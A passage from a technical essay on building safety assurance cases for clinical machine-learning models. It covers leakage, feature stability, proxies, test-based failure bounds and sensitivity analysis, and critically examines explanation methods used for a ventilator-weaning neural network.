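Leakage also changes what the model learns. Across four datasets, the weights of the models built with early feature selection had a typical correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with the weights of the correct models. A perfectly faithful explanation of the attention model whose performance was inflated would list brain connections that predict nothing in new people.

*Hands-on training about overfitting* extends the rule to imputation, normalisation and the choice of age bands, which developers should also base on the training data alone. Breaking the rule may do less damage if the step doesn't use the outcome. When Rosenblatt and colleagues corrected for differences between scanning sites on all the data at once, the correlations changed by about 0.01 at most. An assessor can test a whole pipeline by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and running it again from the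 start, and if the score is still good, the pipeline leaks.

### Whether the selection is stable

A selection made without leakage can still be an accident of which patients happened to be in the training data. To test this, developers draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, allowing repeats, and select features again. After *B* such samples, the selection frequency of feature *j* is

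*π*ⱼ = (number of samples in which the method selects *j*) / *B*.

A common rule is to call a feature stable if *π*ⱼ is at least 0.7, but features in published models can fall well short of that. In *Renal Cell Carcinoma Texture Analysis With the KiTS23 Dataset*, the most stable of six selected features of kidney tumours reappeared in only 111 of 200 samples. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* covered 196 studies and found that fewer than half reported on stability or assessed the features they included.

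The selection method strongly affects how much the selected features vary between samples. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) compared methods that each chose 100 diagnosis codes for predicting opioid use disorder. With the most stable method, the selections from two samples typically shared about 99 codes. With the elastic net, a relative of the lasso, they shared about 82, probably because many diagnoses are correlated.

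The choice among correlated features is partly arbitrary. Suppose the lasso selects systolic pressure in 52% of samples and mean pressure in the other 48%. Neither reaches a 70% selection threshold, although the lasso selects a measure of blood pressure in every sample. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) calls this vote splitting and notes that a method may even select a correlated substitute instead of the feature that carries the real signal. Counting related features as a group helps if the developers group them correctly. A requirement that shock index be important to the model has the same problem, because shock index is the ratio of heart rate to systolic pressure, and a model that has both can do without it.

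A low selection frequency does not show that a feature is irrelevant, as *RobustModelMaker* (2026) also notes of its own selection software. A high frequency does not show that a feature is legitimate either, because a shortcut present throughout the data will be selected in sample after sample. This would happen, for example, if every stop sign in the data stood at a junction.

### Why deleting a forbidden feature leaves its proxies

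A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. Suppose doctors have been giving women 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute less of a drug than men in the same condition, and developers delete gender from the data but keep height before training a model on those doses. If the data contain equal numbers of men and women, men are on average 13 centimetres taller, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the correlation *r* between gender and height is about 0.68. Even if height has no effect of its own on the dose, a linear model will give it weight because it predicts gender, and will reproduce a fraction *r*² of the original gap. That fraction is 0.46, so women would still receive about 0.023 less on average. With several proxies, the fraction is *R*², the share of the variation in gender that the remaining features jointly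 predict, which can come close to 1.

An explanation of this model would attribute its doses to height, and a test that changes only gender would always pass because gender is not an input. Engineers can estimate the risk that the model uses proxies for gender by training a second model to predict gender from the remaining features. Proxies are unlikely to be a problem if the second model fails, but if it succeeds, the first model could be using them, and the engineers have to compare its doses for men and women directly. This comparison requires gender in the verification data, so a team that deletes gender from every record cannot make it.

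Removing the proxies too is rarely a good solution. Creatinine levels, for example, differ between men and women, but doctors also use them to judge how well the kidneys work. Clinicians have to decide which of these features the model needs, and the evidence should include their reasons.

### Justified inputs and proper use

With this evidence, an assurance case can support the claim that the inputs are justified, meaning that the data fit the operating domain, the values are what they appear to be, and there is a reason to include each feature. It should also show that the inputs will be available in use. Hospital records may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A model trained on such records would rely on results that do not yet exist when a doctor asks for advice. Developers therefore have to check that each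 feature's value is available by the time of the prediction, and that the hospitals that will use the model measure it at all.

None of this supports the claim that the model uses its inputs properly. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, and ask only that the data make meeting them possible. Shock index might have the right units, arrive on time and be selected in every sample, and the model could still recommend against a vasopressor because the value is high. To rule that out, engineers have to test the trained model by measuring how its output responds when the inputs change.

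## Testing and sensitivity analysis

Testing checks whether a trained model's outputs meet a requirement. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input or a modelling choice changes, and engineers then decide how much change is acceptable. Engineers can apply both methods directly to the model, without a surrogate.

### Test sets built from requirements

Verifiers start from the requirements and need at least one verification activity for each. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for a log that records the reason for each test and the steps taken to keep the verification data from the developers. Developers who saw the data might fix the particular failures in it and leave the general weakness. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) proposes linking each requirement to a metric, the metric to a test case,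 and the test case to a stored result, in a form that software can check. For the sepsis model, R0 would link to a metric for sudden dose changes, a run on the patient records, and the count of patients affected.

A test set should include cases on the boundaries of the requirement and cases that have caused trouble before. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts stopping distances and behaves safely at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rainfall except three. The verifiers have to gather more data around those three points to find where the failures begin. If the inputs take only a limited set of values, verifiers can test every combination, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes. But 48 clinical features with ten values each would give 10⁴⁸ combinations, so verifiers would have to test a sample.

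A test set full of hard cases is good for finding faults but gives a distorted estimate of how often failures occur. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates the failure rate in use. Acceptance testing needs cases in the same proportions as users will meet them, called the operational profile. In nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A team can use one test set for both purposes if it deliberately oversamples hard cases and then weights each result by how common such cases are in use.

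### Results by subgroup

A component's overall test score depends on the mix of cases in the test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. If the testers report accuracy for cats and dogs separately, a reader can calculate the overall accuracy for any mix and see that the classifier is weaker on dogs.

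Subgroup results support claims about those subgroups, which safety requirements often need. For the sepsis model, the hazards would determine which subgroups are useful. One example is patients already on a high dose, for whom a sudden drop is most dangerous.

### Intervention tests

In an intervention test, verifiers take a real case, change one feature and observe the output. To check that gender does not matter, they switch it in each patient's record, run the model on both versions, and count a violation whenever

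|*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)| > *ε*,

where *ε* is a tolerance they set beforehand. To check direction, they lower the blood pressure and count every patient for whom the recommendation of a vasopressor becomes weaker. To check that shock index matters, they raise it and count the patients whose recommendation changes.

For these requirements, an intervention test is usually stronger evidence than a feature ranking, because it finds and counts the patients whose treatment depends on a low-ranked feature. The ranking can help the team choose which features to test first.

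The result of switching gender supports a claim about the model, not about patients. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that a predictive model alone cannot show whether a feature causes the real outcome. Switching gender also doesn't show whether the model uses height as a proxy for gender.

### How much a clean result proves

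Suppose verifiers test *n* independent cases from the operational profile and find no violations. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 300 cases violates the requirement, the bound on the violation rate is about 1%. This result supports the claim that at most about 1% of cases violate the requirement, but not the claim that none do. If hospitals use the model for 100,000 patients a year, up to about 1,000 violations a year would be consistent with the result. A single violation among the 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. If developers then fix the fault and find no violations when they retest the same 300 cases, the bound does not return to 1%, because those cases have become development data.

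The bound is much weaker for subgroups. If 15 of the 300 patients have liver failure, a test with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% among those patients. Very low failure rates are impractical to show by testing alone. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, unless a proof covers most of the inputs.

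Errors in the labels also weaken the evidence. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) require a stop-sign detector to miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, at 99.99% confidence. To show this in a test on 100,000 images with stop signs, the detector has to miss fewer than 149 without a warning. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, and each wrong label may hide a miss, the limit drops to 64.

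The formula also assumes that the team fixed *n* in advance. A team that checks the bound after every batch and stops when it looks good enough will stop too early more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next case shows a kind of failure not seen before, and this bound remains valid however often the team checks it. In a test on sessions sampled from records of coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%.

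### Do the explained cases represent the operating domain?

The same arithmetic applies to premise 4. If reviewers examine explanations for 300 patients and find no violation, they can claim that they would notice a violation in the explanations of at most about 1% of patients. If they notice only half of the violations present, the bound on actual violations doubles to about 2%.

The 300 patients must also be independent draws from the operational profile. If reviewers examine 300 rows of data from 20 patients, and each patient's rows are nearly identical, the rows provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to 14%. If engineers picked the cases because they looked interesting or gave good results, no bound applies.

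A local explanation describes a neighbourhood of cases and not just one patient, but the neighbourhood can be so small that a few hundred explanations cover little of the domain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region in which it is supposed to hold. They prove that an auditor who sees only the outputs and explanations for random cases may need a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/*λ* to check the rules, where *λ* is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. In one of their examples, with *d* features, a linear rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all cases. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Their definition covers LIME but not SHAP, and an engineer with access to the model can generate extra test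 inputs inside a region. Still, 300 explanations support conclusions about the rest of the domain mainly because the cases were sampled at random, since each explanation may hold only in a small region.

Two other measures are useful but limited. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small set of local explanations and reports coverage, the share of cases that at least one of them explains adequately. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) randomly splits the images in half and compares the most frequent explanations in each half. High overlap suggests that the sample is large enough to reveal the common explanations, but the comparison can miss rare ones and cannot detect a kind of case that is absent from both halves.

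### What distribution shift does to the bound

The bound holds for the mix of cases in the test. If no kind of case is more than *B* times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is at most *B* times the rate in the test. For example, if patients over 80 make up 10% of the test and 30% of those treated, and the mix is otherwise the same, *B* is 3 and a bound of 1% becomes 3%. Li and colleagues correct for shift more precisely by weighting each case, but they also need to know how much more or less common each case is in use than in the test, and a limit on that ratio.

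If a kind of case is missing from the test altogether, no such limit exists. Kläs and colleagues then assume the worst, that the component fails on every case outside the tested domain:

*p* ≤ *p*_test (1 − *p*_out) + *p*_out,

where *p*_test is the bound from testing and *p*_out is the share of use outside the domain. If *p*_test is 1% and *p*_out is 2%, the overall bound is about 3%. More testing cannot bring it below 2%. The team has to estimate *p*_out from records of use and expert judgement, since the test data contain no information about it.

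Monitoring in use can help identify when a component is operating outside the domain it was tested in. Kläs and colleagues would give numerical credit to a GPS check that shows when a car whose detector was tested in Germany has crossed into France. They would not give it to statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain.

Premise 4 is therefore strongest when engineers draw patients at random from recent records of the hospitals that will use the model, take one case from each patient, and state the bound for each important subgroup. Even then, it supports only a claim about a rate, so a requirement that no patient's treatment may depend on gender needs another kind of evidence.

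### One-at-a-time changes and Morris screening

Scholbeck and colleagues distinguish local sensitivity analysis, which examines one point in the input space, from global analysis, which varies the inputs across the whole space. The simplest local method changes one input at a time from a fixed starting point, such as an average patient, and records

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ + *Δ*, …, *x*ₚ) − *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ).

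Changing one input at a time from a single starting point can miss important features. Consider the model *f* = 2*a* + 3*bc*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. At the centre, where all three are zero, changing *b* or *c* alone has no effect because the product *bc* stays at zero. A tester would conclude that only *a* matters. But if *c* is 0.5, raising *b* by 0.5 raises the output by 0.75.

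Morris screening repeats the one-at-a-time changes from many starting points. At each point it calculates the elementary effect

*d*ⱼ = [*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ + *Δ*, …, *x*ₚ) − *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ)] / *Δ*,

then summarises the effects of each input by the mean of their absolute values, *μ**ⱼ, and their standard deviation, *σ*ⱼ. Absolute values prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling. In the example, the effect of *a* is always 2, so *μ** is 2 and *σ* is 0. The effect of *b* is 3*c*, which ranges from −3 to 3, so *μ** is 1.5 and *σ* is about 1.73. A large *σ* shows that the effect depends on where the test starts, either because the input interacts with another or because its own effect is curved.

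Morris screening can help show whether a feature deserves further analysis or can probably be left out. With 48 features and 20 paths through the input space, it takes only 980 runs of the model. Using several paths reduces the risk that an unrepresentative starting point will distort the result, and running intervention tests on several hundred varied patients offers similar protection.

### Sobol indices

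Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of input *j* is

*S*ⱼ = Var(E[*f* | *x*ⱼ]) / Var(*f*),

where E[*f* | *x*ⱼ] is the average output for a given value of *x*ⱼ. It measures the effect of the input on its own. The total index is

*T*ⱼ = E[Var(*f* | *x*₋ⱼ)] / Var(*f*),

where *x*₋ⱼ stands for all the inputs except *x*ⱼ. It measures how much variance remains, on average, when everything except *x*ⱼ is fixed, so it includes interactions.

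In the example, each input has variance 1/3. The term 2*a* contributes 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 and the term 3*bc* contributes 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, for a total of 7/3. The first-order index of *a* is therefore (4/3) / (7/3) = 4/7. For any fixed *b*, the average of 3*bc* over *c* is zero, so the first-order index of *b* is zero. When *a* and *c* are fixed, the remaining variance is 3*c*², which averages 1 over *c*, so the total index of *b* is 1 / (7/3) = 3/7.

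| Measure | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in *f* when the input rises by 0.5 from the centre | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Morris *μ** | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Morris *σ* | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| First-order index | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 4/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

The first-order indices miss *b* and *c*, just as the one-at-a-time test did. To support a claim that a feature does not matter, engineers need the total index. The choice of index also affects whether the model meets a limit on how much one feature can dominate. The total indices sum to 10/7, because the interaction counts once for *b* and once for *c*, so *a* has 40% of the total importance and just meets a limit of 40%. With first-order indices, *a* has 100% of the importance and exceeds the limit.

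A total index can be small even when there is a serious violation, because it is an average. Suppose a model recommends a vasopressor for half of all patients, and gender, which is evenly split and independent of the other features, decides the recommendation for one patient in 250. The total index of gender is only 0.004, which an engineer would probably call negligible, but 40 of every 10,000 patients would receive a recommendation that depended on their gender. Sobol indices also have no sign, so they cannot support a claim about the direction of a feature's effect.

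Sobol indices take more computation than Morris screening. A common procedure for estimating the indices needs 50,000 runs for 48 features with 1,000 base samples. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the usual practice of screening the features first and calculating the indices only for those that remain.

### Inputs that cannot vary independently

The features of a real patient are linked. A patient with a heart rate of 120 and a systolic pressure of 120 has a shock index of 1.0. An intervention that lowers the pressure to 80 without raising the index to 1.5 describes a patient who cannot exist. As Scholbeck and colleagues explain, the model was trained on little or no data from such regions, so its predictions there need not reflect anything real. A violation there may be harmless in practice. If it matters because a faulty sensor or a unit error can produce such a record, it belongs under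 a separate requirement on handling bad data.

Engineers can vary linked inputs together in several ways. They can change the basic measurements and recalculate everything derived from them, or change all the blood-pressure features as one group. For more loosely linked features, they can draw new values from patients who are similar in other respects. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest calculating elementary effects only where the training data are dense.

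Correlation also changes the meaning of Sobol indices. As *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes, they are no longer shares of the variance when inputs depend on each other. Suppose *f* = *a*, and a second input *b*, which the model ignores, has a correlation of 0.9 with *a* (both normally distributed). The first-order index of *b* is 0.81, because knowing *b* tells us a lot about *a*. The total index of *a* is only 0.19, although *a* is the only input the model uses. According to *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025), the total index can still be interpreted as the relative error of the best approximation to the model without that input. Shapley effects, an alternative from game theory, still add up to the whole variance.

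Varying features jointly can hide a model's use of a forbidden feature. If the other features almost determine a patient's gender, the total index of gender will be close to zero even if the model uses gender directly. Switching gender alone would expose that use, but it would also create some unlikely patients. Joint variation is better suited to claims about how the model's output varies across a real population.

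### Sensitivity to modelling choices

Everything so far concerns one trained model. Training again with a different random seed, which sets the starting point for the random steps in training, gives a somewhat different model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings on a fixed test set for 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of the pairs of features, and for 37% when the test sets varied too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that the features identified as important also differ between accurate models of different types.

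Some of the variation comes from random sampling in the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this from the effect of retraining. A team can do the same by rerunning the explanation on a fixed model, then retraining the model with the explanation settings fixed. Summaries of many explanations may be more stable than individual explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that a measure of shortcuts based on many attribution maps remained stable across seeds for two image networks.

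An unstable ranking weakens the claim that the model ranks shock index highly because shock index is medically important, since an equally accurate model would rank it lower. An explanation of the deployed model can still be correct, because the hospital uses only that model. Because the ranking can change, a manufacturer who retrains the model has to repeat the analysis. If each seed has a 30% chance of meeting a ranking criterion, a team that trains ten models has a 97% chance of finding at least one that passes, so the development log should record how many models the team tried.

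Thresholds also need sensitivity analysis. Suppose switching gender from female to male raises every risk score by 0.03 and the model recommends a vasopressor above 0.5. The recommendation changes only for women who score between 0.47 and 0.5. If 1% of women are in that range but 6% score between 0.27 and 0.3, lowering the threshold to 0.3 produces six times as many violations from the same model. The hazard definition also depends on a threshold. Jia's counts of sudden dose changes use a limit of 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and repeating them at 0.5 and 1.0 would show whether the modified model is better at all three limits.

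The team can check its pre-processing choices by repeating the whole acceptance test with each reasonable method of filling in missing values and encoding categories. If the model passes every time, the team can claim that its conclusion does not depend on which of these methods it chose. If the model passes with only some of them, the team has to justify its chosen method in the assurance case, and the claim holds only for that method.

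## An example: predicting when a patient can come off a ventilator

A patient who cannot breathe unaided needs a ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Doctors call the removal of this tube extubation. They may have to put the tube back urgently if they remove it too early, but leaving it in longer than necessary prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. Hospitals follow different procedures for deciding when to extubate, and in some studies as many as a quarter of patients needed the tube again within two or three days.

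Jia and colleagues built a partial safety case for a neural network that advises on when to take a patient off a ventilator. Every hour, the network takes 25 features of a patient and predicts whether the patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. The argument uses three kinds of explanation, each to support a different claim. The network is a research model that no hospital has used on patients.

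The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". It covers both hazards but sets no limit, in hours, on how early or late a prediction may be, so no test result can count as a failure.

### The data and the choice of model

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) describe the network in *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They started with 8,860 admissions and removed children and patients who died in hospital, which left 7,328. They then removed 4,643 patients for whom one of the 25 features was missing throughout or obviously wrong. Finally, they removed 249 patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours, and 137 who had spent less than eight hours on the ventilator. Of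 the remaining 2,299, they randomly assigned 1,839 to training, 229 to tuning and 231 to testing.

The features include age, gender, vital signs, blood results, sedation level and ventilator settings. Each patient has one record per hour. The team filled each missing value with the last value before it or, if there was none, the next value after it. Later values would not be available on a ward, so the network may perform somewhat worse there than in the tests.

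The correct answers used in training were the decisions of doctors in Boston, so the network learned to predict when those doctors would extubate a patient, which may not be the best time. Jia, Kaul and colleagues note that delays in assessing readiness are a common cause of late extubation, and a network that learns from delayed decisions will tend to reproduce them. *Limitations of Retrospective Machine Learning Models for Predicting Tracheostomy After Cardiac Surgery* makes a similar criticism of models that predict whether a patient will need a surgical airway, because that outcome also depends on local practice and individual clinicians' judgement.

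Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model. Their convolutional neural network had the highest area under the ROC curve, at 0.923. Logistic regression, which people can interpret directly, came second at 0.827. They chose the network for its performance and used explanations to compensate for its opacity.

The advantage looks smaller at the threshold the network would use in practice. In the 2021 results, 82% of the network's predictions of readiness were correct, compared with 78% for logistic regression, the readable model. A random forest was correct more often, at 90%, but missed more of the patients who were ready. A team mainly worried about premature extubation could reasonably have chosen the random forest or moved the network's threshold.

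### Influence functions and the failed extubations

In each of the 249 failed extubations, the patient was recorded as ready when doctors removed the tube, but some patients may not have been ready, since premature extubation is one possible cause of failure. Jia and colleagues used influence functions to decide whether to train the network on these cases.

An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Retraining the network without each example in turn would measure a similar effect directly, but takes too long for a large dataset. The version used here comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017).

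Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. For a training example *z*, let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss on *z* rises as each parameter increases. Let *g*(*t*) be the same list for a test case *t*, and let *H* be the curvature of the average loss over the training data (the matrix of its second derivatives). The helpfulness of *z* to *t* is

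*g*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Giving *z* more weight moves the parameters so that the network fits *z* better. They move less in directions where the curvature is high, because a small movement there would quickly worsen the fit to the other examples. The formula multiplies this movement by its effect on the error on *t*. *z* is helpful if the result is positive, because more weight on it would reduce the error on *t*, and harmful if the result is negative.

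Jia and colleagues trained one network without the failed extubations and one with them, and their accuracy differed only slightly. They then randomly picked one test record on which the networks disagreed. The first network correctly predicted that the patient would stay on the ventilator, while the second predicted that the patient was ready to come off. Three of the 15 most harmful training records for this case came from failed extubations. Among the most influential records from failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. The team concluded that including these patients could push the network towards wrong predictions of readiness, and left them out.

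One record is not enough to support that decision. The networks choose between two answers, so whenever they disagree, one is right. Because their accuracy was almost the same, the network trained with the failed extubations must have been right in nearly half of the disagreements, perhaps 48 out of 100. If the team had picked one of those records, including the failed extubations in training might well have looked helpful.

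Three harmful records out of 15 is also unremarkable. When all 249 patients are added to the 1,839 in the training set, they make up 12% of the total. If they also supplied 12% of the hourly records, 15 records drawn at random would include at least three from these patients about a quarter of the time.

Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory behind the method does not hold for models such as neural networks, although the estimates can still be informative. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds that the usual estimate can be inaccurate when developers remove a whole group of examples, as Jia and colleagues did. Counting how often each of the two trained networks wrongly predicted readiness across all the test patients would have shown more directly which was safer.

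Jia, Kaul and colleagues removed the patients whose extubation failed before dividing the data into sets, so these patients were missing from both training and testing. Leaving them out of training is defensible, since their labels may be wrong, but leaving them out of testing is much harder to justify, because they are the patients for whom the hazard may have occurred. The network's score would still be 0.923 even if it had predicted that every one of them was ready hours before the doctors removed the tube.

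A hospital cannot exclude patients whose extubation will fail, because nobody knows in advance who they are. They make up about 10% of the patients who met the other criteria. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case for untested conditions, which here means that the network fails on all of these patients. The bound on its failure rate therefore cannot fall below about 10%, however well the network performs on the other patients.

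Developers can include failed extubations in this kind of work. *An artificial neural network model for predicting successful extubation*, by Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, describes a network trained to predict failure using data from 3,602 patients, 185 of whom had a failed extubation. Jia and colleagues could also have kept the 249 patients for a separate test and counted how often their network predicted readiness just before an extubation that failed. Clinicians would have to review these cases, because some of the failures had causes other than bad timing, but even a rough count would be directly relevant to the requirement.

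### The DeepLIFT ranking and the weaning checklist

The second kind of explanation supports the claim of "valid clinical association", meaning that the network bases its predictions on clinically relevant features. Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method for neural networks that compares the actual input with a reference input chosen by the user. For each neuron, it calculates how much its activation differs between the two inputs. It then works backwards from the output and divides the difference in output among the features, so their scores add up to that difference.

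A simple alarm shows why the team preferred this to the slope of the output. The alarm's output is *a* + *b*, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. A small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so a method based on slopes gives both inputs a score of zero. With a reference of *a* = *b* = 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5.

The network's output runs from 0 (ready for extubation) to 1 (continue ventilation), with a threshold of 0.5. The team's reference was an imaginary patient with the lowest value of every feature in the data, which gives an output of 0.13. A positive score therefore means that a feature moves the prediction towards continued ventilation. The team averaged the scores over the whole dataset and compared the top five features with clinical evidence, including a published checklist of bedside criteria for starting to wean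 patients off the ventilator.

| Rank | Feature | Clinical support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sedation and agitation scale | On the checklist: the patient is cooperative and free of pain |
| 2 | Fraction of oxygen in the air supplied | On the checklist |
| 3 | Ventilator mode | Some modes do not suit patients who breathe for themselves |
| 4 | Peak pressure while breathing in | Indicates how hard the ventilator is working |
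| 5 | PEEP, the pressure kept in the lungs after breathing out | On the checklist |

Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero, as the clinicians expected. Jia and colleagues used this result and the top five features as evidence for the claim.

The low score for gender is weaker evidence than it appears. The network's inputs are all on a scale from 0 to 1, and Jia explains in her thesis that each DeepLIFT score is then the feature's value multiplied by a modified slope. A feature at its lowest value therefore scores zero, even if changing it would strongly affect the network's output. If the team coded gender as 0 and 1, every patient coded 0 has a gender score of zero.

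This happened with one patient's rate of spontaneous breathing, which was 0 and so had a score of 0. Jia, McDermid and Habli (2021) analysed the same patient record in *Enhancing the Value of Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning*, this time using the patient's own values as the reference. When they raised the rate to 13 breaths a minute and made several other changes, the increase in the rate accounted for 0.06 of the fall in the output.

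Averaging can hide even more, because positive and negative scores cancel out. It also almost erases an effect confined to a small subgroup. If ethnicity changed the output by 0.2 for 3% of patients and had no effect on the others, its average score would be 0.006. Averaging the absolute scores within each subgroup would reveal more, and an intervention test would check gender directly.

Four of the top five features raise a different concern because doctors largely control them. Doctors set the ventilator's mode, oxygen and PEEP, and decide how deeply to sedate the patient. When they begin to think a patient is nearly ready, they typically reduce the sedation and the support. The network may therefore be detecting that doctors have already started weaning the patient. Such a network would produce the same ranking and a high test score, but would help little when doctors are slow to notice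 that a patient is ready.

The choice of clinical evidence also affects how good the match looks. In a spontaneous breathing trial, the patient breathes with little or no help for at least half an hour. According to the medical publisher Relias Media, a consensus group from three American professional societies concluded that this trial was the only reliable way to tell whether a patient was ready. The trial is one of the network's 25 features but not one of its top five. In the record that Jia, McDermid and Habli analysed, passing the trial lowered the output by only 0.06 or 0.07, while changing the ventilator mode lowered it by between 0.38 and 0.52. A reviewer who started from the consensus statement might have found the network's priorities alarming.

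Even the measurements that clinicians traditionally use may predict poorly. *Do simple ventilation and gas exchange measurements predict early successful weaning* (Monaco, Drummond and colleagues, 2010) found that these measurements predicted it poorly in unselected intensive-care patients. If the scores are faithful, the ranking shows that the network does not depend mainly on something absurd, but experiments on other networks give some reason to doubt that they are.

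### Counterfactuals for one patient

To support the robustness claim, Jia and colleagues wanted to show that the network does not rely too heavily on a single feature. They used DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for several counterfactuals at once, favouring those that are close to the original, change few features and differ from one another. The user can hold unchangeable features, such as age, constant.

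The team applied DiCE to one record of a 78-year-old woman. The network's output for that record was 0.93, a clear prediction of continued ventilation. DiCE produced three counterfactuals. One changed nine features and the other two changed five each, as shown here.

| Feature | Original | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 24 | 26 | unchanged |
| Oxygen saturation | 98 | unchanged | 96 |
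| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Volume of each breath | 541 | unchanged | 560 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 124 | 108 | unchanged |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | no result | passed | passed |
| Ventilator mode | full support | different mode | partial support |
| Output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues concluded that at least five features have to change to reverse the decision, which shows that the decision is robust for this patient. In her thesis, Jia compares this to having no single point of failure (a safety engineering term for one fault that can cause a hazard by itself).

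The conclusion does not follow, because the search shows only that changing five features is enough. Let *d*\*(*x*) be the distance from patient *x* to the nearest input with a different decision, by whatever measure of distance the team prefers. If a search finds a counterfactual *x*′, then

*d*\*(*x*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The counterfactual puts an upper bound on the distance. Robustness means that no nearby change reverses the decision, so claiming it requires a lower bound, *d*\*(*x*) ≥ *r* for some sufficiently large *r*. Similarly, a counterfactual with five changed features proves only that the minimum is five or fewer, and a better search might find one with two. A poor search can make a fragile model look robust because it finds only distant counterfactuals.

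Jia, McDermid and Habli provide evidence that the minimum number of changed features is below five. They ran DiCE on the same record, with the same output of 0.93, and used DeepLIFT to measure how much each change contributed. One counterfactual again changed five features and lowered the output to 0.27. Changing the ventilator mode contributed 0.38 of the fall, PEEP 0.23 and the breathing trial 0.06. The other two changes contributed less than 0.01 each, so changing the first three features would very probably have been enough.

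Changing one feature may be enough to reverse the decision. In another counterfactual, the change of ventilator mode contributed 0.52 to the fall in output. If it had the same effect by itself, the output would fall from 0.93 to 0.41 and the decision would reverse. The effect may be smaller when nothing else changes, because DeepLIFT divided the combined effect of several changes among them. Anyone with the network can check this by changing only the mode and running it once. Until someone does, the claim that this prediction has no single point of failure is unsupported.

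Engineers can obtain a lower bound by checking every small change. With 25 features and ten values for each, there are about 126 million ways to change up to four features, counting some more than once. Checking them all is feasible for a small network. This would leave the values between the chosen ones unchecked, but mathematical proof can cover those for some models.

Robustness for one patient is also almost no evidence of robustness for others, as Jia and colleagues accept. By the formula for a clean test result, one case without a violation is consistent with violations in up to 95% of cases. They suggest generating counterfactuals for many more patients and combining the distances into a robustness score. That would fix the small sample size, but a score that averages upper bounds is still only an upper bound on the average distance, and it can be high even when some patients are very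 close to a changed decision.

A large distance can also be undesirable. If a patient passes a breathing trial, doctors would want the prediction to move towards readiness. A network that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust, but it would be useless to them. The requirement should therefore specify which changes must not affect the decision, such as a small error in measured heart rate, and which should.

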